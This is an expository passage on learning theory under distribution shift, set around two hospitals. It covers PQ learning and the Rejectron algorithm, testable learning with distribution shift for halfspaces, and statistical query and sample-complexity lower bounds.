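Many methods for distribution shift use an empirical risk minimiser, an algorithm that finds the classifier in the class with the fewest mistakes on some labelled records. The method of Ben-David and Urner uses one, as does the algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues for abstaining on single patients. Theorists often treat the minimiser as an oracle, a subroutine whose running time they don't count.

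The oracle must perform empirical risk minimisation, which is NP-hard even for very simple classes, as Klivans and colleagues point out in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*. They add that the method of Goldwasser and colleagues needs the oracle even if A's inputs follow a Gaussian. For halfspaces, Munteanu and colleagues cite Guruswami and Raghavendra's result that it is NP-hard to distinguish data that some halfspace labels almost perfectly from data on which every halfspace does little better than chance.

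When some halfspace fits all the outcomes, linear programming finds one quickly. This doesn't help with estimating a distance between the hospitals, because that requires predicting which hospital each record came from. There may be no halfspace that fits those labels, even if one fits every outcome.

In practice, people replace the number of mistakes with a smoother measure that gradient descent can minimise, such as the logistic loss. If the resulting classifier can tell the hospitals apart, the distance between them is at least a certain size. If it can't, a better classifier may still exist. So this method gives only a lower limit on the distance, while the error bound needs an upper limit. The approximate distances in the part-of-speech experiment have this weakness, as do neural-network substitutes for the discrepancy.

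### What the bounds explain

The bounds were meant to explain when transfer works, and hardness results do not affect that use. Ben-David describes them as answering the question "When is domain adaptation not needed?" When the discrepancy and λ are small, ordinary training on A's records is enough. The learner never computes the discrepancy, so training takes no longer than it would without shift. Extra computation is needed only if B wants to check that the discrepancy and λ are small before relying on that assumption.

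Other explanatory measures do not rely on the worst case. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* assigns probabilities to the possible combinations of training marginal, test marginal and labelling rule. It then measures how uncertain B's labels remain after the learner has seen all its data, and proves that this uncertainty gives a lower bound on any learner's error.

### A weaker property that is enough

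Hospital B can trust a particular classifier h even when the discrepancy is large, as long as h and a good concept f don't disagree much more often at B than at A. Chandrasekaran and colleagues define the localised discrepancy as the largest increase in this disagreement from A to B, over all f in a neighbourhood of h. The neighbourhood can be small if training guarantees that it contains a good concept.

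For example, suppose A's patients are spread evenly between the ages of 20 and 100, and the treatment helps everyone above some age. Training shows that this age is between 59 and 61, so h uses 60. All of B's patients are between 30 and 40. The discrepancy is 0.875, because thresholds at 30 and 40 disagree on one-eighth of A's patients and all of B's. But h can be wrong only about patients aged 59 to 61, and B has none, so h's test error is 0.

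For arbitrary pairs of distributions, telling a large localised discrepancy from a small one is still NP-hard when h is fixed to be the constant rule −1 and f can be any halfspace. The hardness proof already covers this case, because one of its two halfspaces was that rule.

Efficient methods therefore assume that A's marginal has a known shape, and they weaken the requirements on the test. With high probability, the test must reject if the localised discrepancy is large and accept if the two marginals are equal. If the marginals differ but the localised discrepancy is small, the test may accept or reject. Hospital B will sometimes reject a classifier that would have worked, but it no longer has to compute the discrepancy.

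## Abstaining on individual test points

Hospital B can use a classifier for most of its patients and leave the rest to its doctors. Goldwasser and colleagues formalized this idea in a model called PQ learning, where P is the training marginal and Q is the test marginal. The model does not assume that P and Q are close.

### What PQ learning requires

A PQ learner receives labelled records from A and unlabelled records from B. It outputs a classifier h and a selector, which is a set S of inputs to accept. Patients in S get the label h(x), and for all others the learner abstains. Two rates measure the result:

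- the test error, which is the probability that a new patient from B is in S and gets the wrong label
- the training rejection rate, which is the probability that a new patient from A is outside S

The sum of these rates must be at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for every pair of marginals and every true labelling rule in the concept class.

No learner can guarantee both few errors and few rejections at B, the hospital that will use the classifier, so the limit on rejections applies at A instead. In the age-60 example, the only way to guarantee few errors is to reject nearly all of B's patients.

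A low rejection rate at A still limits rejections at B if the hospitals are similar. The rejected inputs form a single set, and the probability of any set differs between A and B by at most the total variation distance. Therefore

test rejection rate ≤ training rejection rate + total variation distance.

If the marginals are equal, B rejects no more often than A. If they share no inputs, the bound is 1 and therefore uninformative.

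Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a bound that is often tighter. It applies to inputs that are at most Λ times as likely at B as at A. The probability that a test input is of this kind and the learner rejects it is at most Λ times the training rejection rate. In their example, the training set has photographs of mushrooms spread evenly over 100 species, and the test set has photographs spread evenly over ten, of which nine are familiar and one is new. The total variation distance is 0.91, so under the simpler bound, a learner that rejects 0.1% of training photographs could reject up to 91.1% of test photographs. But each of the nine familiar species is only ten times as likely in the test set as in the training set. Rejected photographs of these species therefore make up at most 1% of the test set, and the new species adds at most 10%, for a total of at most 11%.

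### Learning an interval

Suppose the treatment helps exactly those patients whose risk score lies in an unknown interval. At A it helped patients with scores from 40 to 55, and the nearest patients it did not help had scores of 37 and 58. The interval must begin between 37 and 40 and end between 55 and 58. A learner that abstains inside those two gaps makes no errors, whatever B's patients are like. If A has many records, the gaps are narrow and few of A's future patients fall into them. The learner doesn't need B's records to decide where to abstain.

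The problem is harder if the treatment helped nobody at A, because the interval could then lie in any gap between neighbouring scores. If the learner predicts "no benefit" everywhere, all of B's patients might have scores inside the interval, and every prediction would be wrong. If it abstains in every gap, it makes no prediction for practically all of A's future patients, because a new score almost never equals an old one.

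The learner can solve this problem using B's unlabelled records. Suppose each hospital has 10,000 records. The learner abstains in every gap that contains more than 100 of B's records and predicts "no benefit" everywhere else. The true interval lies inside a single gap, so the learner is wrong about at most 100 of B's records, or 1%. Fewer than 100 gaps can contain more than 100 records each. Even if these are the widest gaps, they typically account for about 6% of A's future patients. Raising the cut-off to 240 records brings both limits close to 2.5%.

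Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, note that abstention and unlabelled test data are both provably necessary for PQ learning. A hospital that must treat each patient on arrival may not have the test data in advance. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a later check can still be useful, for example if it reveals a cluster of unusual lung scans some time after a new disease appears.

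### Rejectron

If B knew both marginals exactly, its selector could reject every kind of patient that is more than 1/ε times as likely at B as at A. These patients make up less than ε of A's patients, and the test error on the others is at most 1/ε times the training error. With ε = 0.1 and a training error of 1%, the selector would reject at most 10% of A's patients, and the test error on the others would be at most 10%. But estimating the marginals accurately enough can take an impossibly large number of records, as in the example with 100 yes-or-no answers.

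The Rejectron algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues uses the concept class instead. Given n records from each hospital, it works as follows in the realisable setting.

1. Train a classifier h with the fewest possible mistakes on A's records. Some concept fits them all, so h makes none.
2. Accept all inputs to begin with.
3. Search the class for a concept c that agrees with h on A's records but disagrees with it on as many of B's accepted records as possible. The score of c is the share of B's records that are still accepted and on which c and h disagree, minus n + 1 times the share of A's records on which they disagree.
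4. If the best score is at most ε, stop and output h with the current selector.
5. Otherwise, reject every input on which c and h disagree, and go back to step 3.

The factor n + 1 ensures that c fits all of A's records. One disagreement on those records lowers the score by (n + 1)/n, which is more than c could gain at B.

Suppose the treatment helps everyone above some unknown age. It helped all of A's patients aged 60 or over and none aged 50 or under, and A had no patients in between. The learned rule h predicts that the treatment helps patients aged 55 or over. B has 100 patients, including 12 aged 51 to 54 and 20 aged 55 to 59. ε is 0.05.

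In the first round, the rule "benefit from age 60" also fits A's records but disagrees with h on 20 of B's patients, so Rejectron rejects ages 55 to 59. In the second round, "benefit from age 51" disagrees with h on the 12 patients aged 51 to 54, and Rejectron rejects them too. Every rule that fits A's records now agrees with h on B's remaining 68 patients, so the algorithm stops. If B had only three patients aged 51 to 54, Rejectron would have stopped after one round, leaving a risk of three errors.

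Rejectron always stops because each round rejects more than a fraction ε of B's records. With ε = 0.05, it runs for fewer than 20 rounds.

h makes few mistakes on the accepted records because the true concept f is one of the candidates in step 3. It agrees with h on all of A's records, so its score is the share of B's records that the algorithm accepts and h gets wrong. If that share were above ε, the algorithm would not have stopped.

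Few of A's future patients fall in the rejected region. The region contains none of A's n records, because h and every c agree on all of them, and a region that is simple to describe and contains none of n random records probably has low probability. Here h and fewer than 1/ε concepts describe the region, so if the class has VC dimension v, the rejection rate on A's future patients is at most about v/(nε), ignoring logarithmic factors. A smaller ε means fewer errors but more rejections, and the two balance when ε is about √(v/n).

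With ε set to

ε\* = √(8v ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n,

the theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, a test error of at most 2ε\* and a training rejection rate of at most ε\*. For halfspaces on ten measurements, with a million records from each hospital and δ = 0.05, the limits are about 7.2% and 3.6%. With 10,000 records, the limit on the test error is about 60%, which is useless.

A version of the guarantee also covers adversaries such as spammers. The adversary may look at h and then submit any test set, such as thousands of copies of one input that h gets wrong. Rejectron chooses its selector after seeing this set, and the inputs that it accepts and h misclassifies make up at most a small share of the set. Rejectron also rejects few of the genuine inputs that the adversary leaves unchanged.

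Step 3 requires empirical risk minimisation. The algorithm copies each of A's records n + 1 times with the label that h gives it, adds each of B's accepted records once with the opposite of h's label, and finds the concept with the fewest mistakes on this artificial data. This minimisation can take too long even for simple classes, as the previous section explained. Kalai and Kanade replace the minimiser with a learner that only has to tolerate one-sided noise, and *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives efficient algorithms for PQ learning.

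### The cost of allowing any shift

Without shift, a good learner's error in the realisable setting is roughly proportional to v/n. Rejectron's rate is √(v/n), so reaching a limit of 1% takes on the order of 100 times as many records. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some classes, no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

In one instance of their construction, A has 80,000 equally likely kinds of patient, and B has only the first 400 of them, also equally likely. The treatment helps exactly two kinds, both among those 400. The VC dimension is 2. With 10,000 records from A, about 350 of B's 400 kinds typically never appear in the data, and the learner has no way to tell them apart. It has three options for the unseen kinds:

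- If it rejects them all, it rejects about 0.44% of A's patients.
- If it predicts no benefit for all of them, it usually misses both kinds that benefit, which are 0.5% of B's patients.
- If it predicts benefit for all of them, it is wrong for nearly 90% of B's patients.

Without shift, predicting no benefit would be wrong for at most two patients in 80,000. More unlabelled records would not help, because the lower bound holds even if B's marginal distribution is known exactly.

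### Selecting without labels

URejectron is a variant that chooses the selector without labels. It searches for two concepts that agree on all of A's records but disagree on many of B's, instead of comparing candidates with h. It rejects the inputs on which the two concepts disagree and repeats the search. This is close to computing the discrepancy, except that URejectron removes the region that makes the discrepancy large.

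B can combine the resulting selector with any classifier that is in the class and fits A's records. The method also works for problems with more than two labels. But it needs a minimiser for the larger class of disagreements between pairs of concepts, and it may reject patients unnecessarily. In the age example, suppose A also had no patients aged 20 to 30, but some aged 18 and 19. The thresholds 20 and 31 agree on all of A's patients, so URejectron rejects ages 20 to 30 if B has enough such patients. Rejectron accepts them because A's labels show that the true threshold is above 50.

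A single classifier from the class cannot always tell A's patients from B's, so training one and rejecting the patients who clearly come from B does not always work. In the earlier example with four clusters in the plane, every halfspace in the class contains half of each hospital's patients. Kalai and Kanade use a similar example to motivate their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, which first divides the patients by the label that h predicts. Within each part, a halfspace can then separate the two hospitals' patients.

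### When no concept is perfect

All these guarantees assume that one concept labels every patient correctly. Suppose instead that some concept has an error of at most η in each hospital. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no learner can then guarantee an expected sum of test error and training rejection rate below √(η/8), however much data it has.

Suppose η = 2%. Ten rare kinds of patient each make up 1% of hospital A's patients, and the treatment helps nobody at A. Hospital B has only these ten kinds, in equal numbers, and there the treatment helps exactly one of them. The concept that predicts benefit for that kind alone has an error of 1% at A and 0 at B, but the learner cannot tell from its data which kind it is. If it rejects all ten, it rejects 10% of A's patients. If it predicts no benefit for all ten, it is wrong for 10% of B's. For any mixture of these two choices, the rejection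 rate at A and the error rate at B still add up to 10% on average. The difficulty arises because the outcome for one kind of patient differs between the hospitals, so this is no longer covariate shift.

Rejectron comes within a constant factor of the lower bound if the learner knows η and reduces the factor n + 1 accordingly. But the constants are large. For η = 2% in both hospitals, the theorem allows a test error of about 44% and a training rejection rate of about 80%, even with unlimited data. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that PQ learning may be especially hard where machine learning can't achieve a low error.

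Random mistakes in A's labels are less harmful. If each label is wrong with probability below a known limit that is less than 1/2, a learner with enough extra records can first correct the labels and then run Rejectron as before.

### Experiments with handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tried the approach on images of eight lower-case letters (a, d, e, h, l, n, r and t), with 7,000 training images of each. They built two test sets of 48,000 images, in which half the images were ordinary lower-case letters.

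In the adversarial design, the researchers created the other half by imitating a spammer. For each letter, they found one image that the classifier got wrong and made 3,000 near-copies of it, changing the brightness of a single pixel by at most 4 levels out of 256. In the natural design, the other half consisted of capital versions of the same letters.

The experiments used a simplified, one-round URejectron, which trains a model to tell training images from test images and rejects images that the model scores as likely test images. The classifiers were a random forest, which combines many decision trees and had an error rate of 3.6% on ordinary letters, and a small neural network, which had an error rate of 1.3%. In both designs, with a suitable cut-off, the method rejected few ordinary letters and made few errors on the test images it accepted.

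For comparison, they ran SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns when to abstain from training data alone.

| Test images | SelectiveNet's rejection rate | SelectiveNet's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary letters | 21.08% | 0.02% |
| Natural design | 45.89% | 0.81% |
| Adversarial design | 24.04% | 76.78% |

SelectiveNet handled the capitals well but failed on the repeated mistakes, as any method that ignores the test data must. (Half the images in the adversarial design were ordinary letters, so the 76.78% presumably refers to the adversarial copies only.)

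*Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) adds an experiment on classifying digits as even or odd. The training images showed only the digits 0 to 5, while half the test images showed 6 to 9. The simplified URejectron achieved a better trade-off between rejections and errors than SelectiveNet.

These experiments show that the idea can work in easy cases. Thousands of near-copies of eight images are simple to detect. The one-round method also lacks the theorem's guarantee, and the researchers could see the error rate at every cut-off only because they had the test labels, which Hospital B would not have. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) later introduced a practical test for shift, motivated mainly by Rejectron.

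### Rejecting too many patients

One criticism of PQ learning is that it allows a learner to reject almost everyone at B. Montasser, who helped develop the model, acknowledges that the learner may abstain on many test inputs, perhaps all of them. Rejecting many patients also weakens the error guarantee, because it counts errors as a share of all B's patients, including those rejected. If the test error is 5% but the learner accepts only 10% of patients, half of the accepted patients get the wrong label.

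Some of these rejections are unavoidable, as in the age-60 example. In the realisable setting, Rejectron rejects an input only if two concepts that fit all of A's records label it differently. It can therefore reject far fewer patients than the total variation bound allows. In the example with even and odd risk scores, the bound allows it to reject all of B's patients. But if A's records include every even score, two thresholds that fit them can disagree on at most one odd score, which accounts for 0.2% of B's patients. Rejectron then stops immediately and rejects nobody for any ε of at least 0.2%.

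B can also measure the rejection rate on its own unlabelled records before it uses the classifier. If the rate is 90%, B will at least know that A's data is of little use to it.

The same problem arises when a system makes a series of decisions. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies systems that learn by imitating an expert, such as a self-driving car trained on dry roads and then driven in a blizzard. A car that always stops is safe but useless, so the car must also rarely stop under training conditions. If Rejectron is run separately at each of H steps, the number of training runs needed grows with H². The paper's algorithm, SeqRejectron, avoids this growth if the total penalty for mistakes in a run stays bounded.

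### Rejecting some groups more than others

A learner with a low overall rejection rate can still reject a minority group at a high rate. Suppose a group makes up 1% of A's patients and 30% of B's. The definition of PQ learning allows a learner to reject the entire group and still have a training rejection rate of only 1%, while turning away 30% of B's patients.

Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using PQ learning in such cases. Their example is software that classifies people's gender from photographs. Commercial versions were highly inaccurate for people with dark skin, probably because the training photographs mostly showed people with light skin. Abstaining more often for people with dark skin could also harm them. The researchers recommend collecting more diverse training data, even at greater expense, or in some cases not using machine learning at all.

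They note that abstaining can protect an underrepresented group from harmful mistakes. But it can also withhold predictions that would have been correct, or single out people who would rather remain anonymous. And it lets designers avoid collecting representative data.

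## Accepting or rejecting a whole test set

A PQ learner decides separately for each patient whether to use A's classifier. Hospital B may instead want a single decision that covers all its patients. The learning model for this second case grew out of an earlier problem with only one hospital, where the assumption in doubt is about that hospital's own data.

### Certifying a learner when labels are noisy

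Agnostic learning is usually intractable if the inputs can have any distribution. Fast algorithms for halfspaces exist if the inputs are Gaussian, but a user rarely knows whether they are. If they aren't, the algorithm still outputs a classifier, which may be much worse than the best halfspace.

Testing whether the inputs are Gaussian doesn't help because, as *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) notes, no test can establish this in total variation distance.

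Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, proposed testing only what the learner needs. Their model, testable agnostic learning, pairs a learner with a tester and sets two requirements:

- For every distribution of labelled records, it is unlikely that the tester accepts and the learner's error exceeds opt + ε.
- If the inputs follow the assumed distribution, the tester probably accepts.

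The tester may accept inputs that are not Gaussian, as long as the learner still succeeds on them. For halfspaces, Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's tester compares averages of products of measurements with the values those averages would have if the data were Gaussian. The tester and learner together take about d^(1/ε⁴) steps. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan report that *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning* (2022) cut this to about d^(1/ε²), which matches the running time of the fastest agnostic learner without a tester.

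Without label noise, the problem is trivial. The user sets aside some labelled records and counts the classifier's mistakes on them. Since some concept labels every record correctly, an error above ε means that the learner failed. The learner succeeds whenever its assumption holds, so a failure means that the assumption is false and the tester can safely reject.

With noise, the same count is not enough to decide whether to accept or reject. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan give the example of a learner with ε = 0.01 whose classifier gets 25% of fresh records wrong. The learner may have missed a nearly perfect halfspace because the inputs were not Gaussian, in which case the tester must reject. Or the inputs may be Gaussian and every halfspace may have an error of at least 24%, in which case the tester must accept.

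### What TDS learning requires

Hospital B has no labels, so it can't count mistakes on fresh records even when the labels contain no noise. Klivans and colleagues defined testable learning with distribution shift, or TDS learning, for this situation. A TDS learner receives labelled records from A, whose marginal is a known distribution such as a Gaussian, and unlabelled records from B. It either rejects, or accepts and outputs a classifier. In the realisable setting it must satisfy two conditions:

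- Soundness: for every test marginal, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner either rejects or outputs a classifier with test error at most ε.
- Completeness: if the test marginal equals the training marginal, the learner accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

In the agnostic setting, the limit on the test error also includes a multiple of λ.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that a rejection comes with no guarantee. The learner may reject even when the shift is harmless, as in the earlier example with even and odd risk scores.

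Soundness limits how often the learner accepts and outputs a bad classifier, but not how often the classifier is bad when the learner accepts. If δ is 1% and the learner rejects B's records 99.5% of the time, it could output a bad classifier every time it accepts without violating soundness. A hospital that keeps drawing fresh samples until the learner accepts therefore loses the guarantee.

The missing labels also make it harder to reduce δ. With labels from B, one could run the learner several times and keep the classifier that did best on fresh records. Klivans and colleagues needed a separate argument to show that repetition still works without labels.

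Any PQ learner can serve as a TDS learner. It accepts the test set if its selector turns away only a small share of B's records, and then applies the classifier to all of them. The test error is at most the PQ error plus the share turned away. If the marginals are equal, the selector turns away as few patients at B as at A, so the learner accepts. TDS learning is therefore never harder than PQ learning, and Klivans and colleagues later proved that the two are equivalent when A's marginal can be anything. TDS learning is useful when A's marginal has a known shape, because there are then efficient algorithms that don't need an empirical risk minimisation oracle.

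### Halfspaces through the origin

Suppose A's measurements, after rescaling, follow a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, so the average patient is at the origin. The treatment helps exactly the patients on one side of a hyperplane through the origin. Let v be the unit vector perpendicular to the hyperplane that points toward the patients the treatment helps. The label of x is then the sign of v·x.

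Klivans and colleagues learn such rules with the disagreement-region method:

1. Use A's labelled records to find a direction v̂ that is very likely within a small distance β of v.
2. Call one of B's records doubtful if two directions within β of v̂ give it different labels. This happens when |v̂·x| is at most about β times the length of x.
3. Reject if more than 3ε/4 of B's records are doubtful. Otherwise accept, and output the halfspace with direction v̂.

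The true direction is one of the candidates in step 2, so the classifier can be wrong only about doubtful records. Soundness therefore holds for every test marginal. The remaining ε/4 allows for the difference between B's sample and B's whole distribution.

Completeness requires doubtful records to be rare at A. With d = 100, most of A's records have a length close to 10. If β = 0.005, a record is doubtful when |v̂·x| is at most about 0.05, which is true of 4% of A's patients. For ε = 0.1, the limit in step 3 is 7.5%, so the learner accepts if there is no shift. If β were 0.02, about 16% of A's own patients would be doubtful, and the learner would reject even without shift.

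The learner therefore has to know the direction much more accurately than it would without shift. Two halfspaces whose directions are 0.005 apart disagree on 0.16% of A's patients, but 4% are doubtful because each candidate disagrees with v̂ on its own thin wedge, and together the wedges fill a band around the boundary. The ratio of the band's size to a single candidate's error is a standard quantity in active learning, where the learner chooses which records to have labelled. For halfspaces through the origin, a β of about ε^(3/2)/√d is small enough. Up to constants and logarithms, the method needs (d/ε)^(3/2) labelled records from A and d/ε + 1/ε² unlabelled ones from B, and it is fully polynomial.

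The method accepts many shifts that a comparison of the marginals would reject. It accepts B if all of B's patients are far from the boundary, because none of them are doubtful. A change of units, as in the earlier example with two spheres, doesn't affect the result, because it multiplies |v̂·x| and the length of x by the same factor. The method rejects B if its patients cluster near the boundary, where a small error in the direction can change the predicted label.

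### Halfspaces far from the origin

The method fails when the boundary can be anywhere. Suppose d = 100 and the treatment helps only patients beyond a hyperplane at distance √d = 10 from the origin. About one in 10^23 of A's patients is beyond it, so every label in the training data is −1, and A's records contain no information about the hyperplane's direction.

Any patient whose record is longer than 10 would be beyond the boundary if the boundary lay in that patient's direction. This makes almost half of A's own patients doubtful, so the learner would have to reject even without shift. To avoid this, it would need a number of labelled records exponential in d. It also can't predict "no benefit" for everyone, because all of B's patients might be beyond the boundary.

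Klivans and colleagues solve the problem with an algorithm that treats two cases separately, depending on how common the rarer label is at A.

When both labels are reasonably common, the learner averages y·x over A's labelled records, where y is the label. Perpendicular to v, the measurements are independent of the label and average to zero, so the average points along v. The learner then picks the distance from the origin that gives the fewest mistakes. It counts B's doubtful records as before, but now allows for small errors in the distance as well as the direction. This takes time polynomial in d and 1/ε.

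**Suppose nearly all labels are the same**, say −1. To check that few of B's patients are far from the center in any direction, the learner computes B's average of every monomial, or product of measurements, up to some degree k. It rejects B if any average differs noticeably from its Gaussian value, and otherwise predicts −1 for everyone.

To see why this check is enough, let τ be the distance of the boundary from the origin. For any even k, Markov's inequality gives

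share of B's patients beyond the boundary ≤ average of (v·x)^k / τ^k.

The learner doesn't know v, but (v·x)^k is a weighted sum of monomials of degree k. If the averages of these monomials all match their Gaussian values, the average of (v·x)^k is close to its Gaussian value for every direction v. That value is 1 for k = 2, 3 for k = 4, 15 for k = 6 and 105 for k = 8. The table shows the bounds for τ = 4 when the averages match exactly. At this τ, about one in 32,000 of A's patients is beyond the boundary.

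| Degree k | Largest share of B's patients beyond the boundary | Monomials of degree at most k, for d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.3% | about 5,000 |
| 4 | 1.2% | 4.6 million |
| 6 | 0.37% | 1.7 billion |
| 8 | 0.16% | 350 billion |

The algorithm uses this check only when the rarer label is so rare that τ² must be a large multiple of log(1/ε). A degree proportional to log(1/ε) then brings the bound below ε, and the whole algorithm takes d^O(log 1/ε) steps. Learning halfspaces from moments alone, without recovering the direction, takes about d^(1/ε²) steps. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the exponent is 2.3 instead of 100. The algorithm's running time is polynomial in d for any fixed ε, but not in 1/ε.

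### Why rare labels are costly

A faster algorithm for the rare-label case would have to avoid statistical queries. *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) proves the first statistical query lower bounds specific to TDS learning. It shows that no fully polynomial statistical query algorithm can learn a single general halfspace unless both labels are reasonably common at A. The paper calls a concept ε-balanced if each label makes up at least a fraction ε of A's patients.

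The proof turns a TDS learner into a detector that distinguishes two possible marginals for B. The learner receives records from A, all labeled −1. B's marginal is either the same Gaussian as A's or a distribution that puts at least a 10ε fraction of its patients beyond a distant boundary in some unknown direction.

- If B's marginal is Gaussian, the learner must accept and predict −1 for nearly everyone.
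- If B has the extra patients, their true labels might all be +1, because A's records are consistent with that. The learner must then reject, or predict +1 for most of them.

One more query gives the share of B's patients that the classifier labels +1, and that share shows which marginal B has. A fast TDS learner could therefore serve as a fast test for whether a distribution has too many points far out in some unknown direction.

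This detection problem is hard if B's marginal looks Gaussian in every direction except the unknown one, and its low-degree moments in that direction match a Gaussian's. A small example of matching moments is a variable that is 0 with probability 2/3 and √3 or −√3 with probability 1/6 each. Its moments agree with a standard Gaussian's up to degree 5, but it equals √3 about 17% of the time, while a standard Gaussian is at least that large only 4% of the time. The construction in the proof matches more moments and puts its extra patients much further out.

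A statistical query algorithm then needs either a number of queries exponential in a power of d, or answers accurate to about d^(−log 1/ε), ignoring a log log factor in the exponent. This lower bound nearly matches the two-case algorithm. The theorem sets d = ε^(−1/4), so d is 100 when ε is 10^(−8). The theorem does not rule out algorithms that are polynomial in d but exponential in 1/ε.

### Intersections of halfspaces

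An intersection of halfspaces predicts benefit only for patients on the correct side of every boundary. In the hard case for two halfspaces through the origin, there are again very few +1 labels, because the halfspaces face in almost opposite directions and their intersection is a thin wedge that contains almost none of A's patients. At B, however, a sizeable share of patients may be exactly on a hyperplane, half of which is inside the wedge. A statistical query learner then needs about d^c steps, where c grows without limit as ε shrinks.

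If the intersection is balanced and all its boundaries pass through the origin, Klivans and colleagues give a fully polynomial algorithm for any fixed number of halfspaces. It uses A's records to find a low-dimensional space that nearly contains all the relevant directions, and covers that space with a fine grid of candidates. It then checks on B's records that small changes to a candidate's direction change few labels, which ensures that at least one combination of candidates does well at B. Finally, it keeps every combination with a low training error and rejects if any two of them disagree on more than ε/2 of B's records. This computes a discrepancy by brute force, which is feasible because the list of candidates is short.

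Balance is not enough for two general halfspaces. Suppose one boundary passes through the origin and divides A's patients in half, while the other is so far away that none of A's records lie beyond it. If there were no shift, a learner could ignore the distant boundary. At B, however, a share q of the patients may lie beyond it, and their true labels are all −1.

A detector built from a TDS learner here runs the learner twice, swapping the two sides of the visible boundary the second time. If the learner accepts both times, the detector measures the share of B's patients labeled +1 in each run. If the learner made no errors, the two shares would add up to 1 − q, so at least one would be below 1/2. With a Gaussian marginal, both would be close to 1/2. The lower bound is therefore about the same as for a single unbalanced halfspace.

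| Concept | Labels at A | Cost for statistical query learners |
|---|---|---|
| One halfspace through the origin | Any | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| One general halfspace | Balanced | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| One general halfspace | Any | About d^(log 1/ε) |
| Two halfspaces through the origin | Balanced | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| Two halfspaces through the origin | Any | At least d^c, with c growing as ε shrinks |
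| Two general halfspaces | Balanced | At least about d^(log 1/ε) |

Chandrasekaran and colleagues later removed the factor d^O(log 1/ε) from the running time for intersections of halfspaces, making the running time polynomial in d. This does not contradict the lower bounds, because they assume a relationship between d and ε.

### Comparison with PAC and agnostic learning

TDS learning includes PAC learning as the special case without shift, so it is at least as hard. Klivans and colleagues show that realisable TDS learning, where labels are free of noise, is harder than agnostic learning for some classes and easier for others. The table gives approximate running times, ignoring the dependence on ε except for halfspaces.

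| Class and training marginal | PAC learning | Agnostic learning | Realisable TDS learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone functions, uniform | 2^√d | 2^√d | At least 2^(0.04d) |
| Convex sets, Gaussian | 2^√d | 2^√d | At least 2^(0.04d) |
| Parity functions, uniform | Polynomial | Nearly 2^d (conjectured) | Polynomial |
| Halfspaces, Gaussian | Polynomial | d^(1/ε²) | d^(log 1/ε) |

TDS learning can be easy when agnostic learning seems hard, as with parity functions, which depend on whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd. If a new record is the sum of some of A's records, adding bit by bit and counting 1 + 1 as 0, then their labels determine its label. The learner can therefore label all such sums without error, and reject B if more than a small share of its records are not such sums.

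Without shift, few records would fail this check. In any collection of records with d bits, at most d are not sums of the others. So with d = 100 and 10,000 records from A, a new patient from A fails with probability at most 1%. The argument works for any training marginal, but it requires every label to be correct. A few wrong labels can make the sums wrong, which is why noise makes parity functions so hard to learn.

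The halfspace comparison is between noiseless TDS learning and noisy learning without shift. Stavropoulos notes that the lower bounds for agnostic learning don't directly carry over to agnostic TDS learning.

### Why monotone functions take exponentially many records

Suppose a record consists of d yes-or-no answers. A labelling rule is monotone if changing an answer from no to yes never turns a patient whom the treatment helps into one whom it doesn't. Suppose also that A's records are drawn uniformly from all possible records, and that ε and δ are at most 0.1. Klivans and colleagues prove that, for large enough d, a TDS learner for monotone rules then needs at least 2^(0.04d) records from one of the hospitals, however much computing time it has.

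The proof uses a list S of 2^(0.1d) random records. We say a patient covers a record if the patient answers yes wherever the record has a yes. The proof compares three situations.

| Situation | Labels at A | B's patients |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | All −1 | Uniform over all possible records |
| Harmless shift | All −1 | Uniform over S |
| Harmful shift | +1 for patients who cover a record in S, −1 for the rest | Uniform over S |

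The rule in the harmful shift is monotone, and it labels every patient at B +1 because each covers their own record. Without shift, the learner must accept the test set and predict −1 for most of B's patients, while under the harmful shift it must either reject the test set or predict +1 for most of them. But with fewer than 2^(0.04d) records from each hospital, the learner can hardly distinguish the two cases.

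If d = 1,000, the learner has at most 2^40 (about 10^12) records from each hospital, and S has 2^100 (about 10^30).

- Going from no shift to the harmless shift changes only B's records. The learner can notice this only through records that repeat because S is finite, which changes its behaviour with probability at most 2^80/2^100, about one in a million.
- Going from the harmless to the harmful shift changes only A's labels. A random patient covers a random record with probability (3/4)^1000, because each answer fits with probability 3/4. Even across all 2^140 pairs of a record from A and a record in S, the chance that anyone covers anything is below 10^(−80). Practically always, then, all of A's labels are still −1.

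The learner must therefore behave almost identically without shift and under the harmful shift, so it can't meet both requirements. Without shift, this concept would be trivial to learn, because predicting −1 for everyone is almost always right at A.

The proof for convex sets uses the same three situations. In high dimensions, nearly all Gaussian records have about the same length and are far from one another. The proof takes a ball around the origin, just small enough to contain less than 1% of A's patients, and extends it by a spike to nearly every record in S. The extended set is convex, and its spikes almost certainly miss all of A's records. A's labels are then the same as for the ball alone, but the set contains nearly all of B's patients.

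Rubinfeld and Vasilyan had already proved exponential lower bounds for testable agnostic learning of monotone functions and convex sets, and found them surprising. The standard agnostic learners for these classes, like the one for halfspaces, fit low-degree polynomials to the labels. Comparing low-degree moments is enough to certify the result for halfspaces, but it can't be enough for these two classes, even though low-degree polynomials approximate both well under the training marginal.

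## Sandwiching polynomials and the matching of moments

Moment matching can't certify monotone functions, because ordinary approximation by low-degree polynomials is too weak a property when the patients change.

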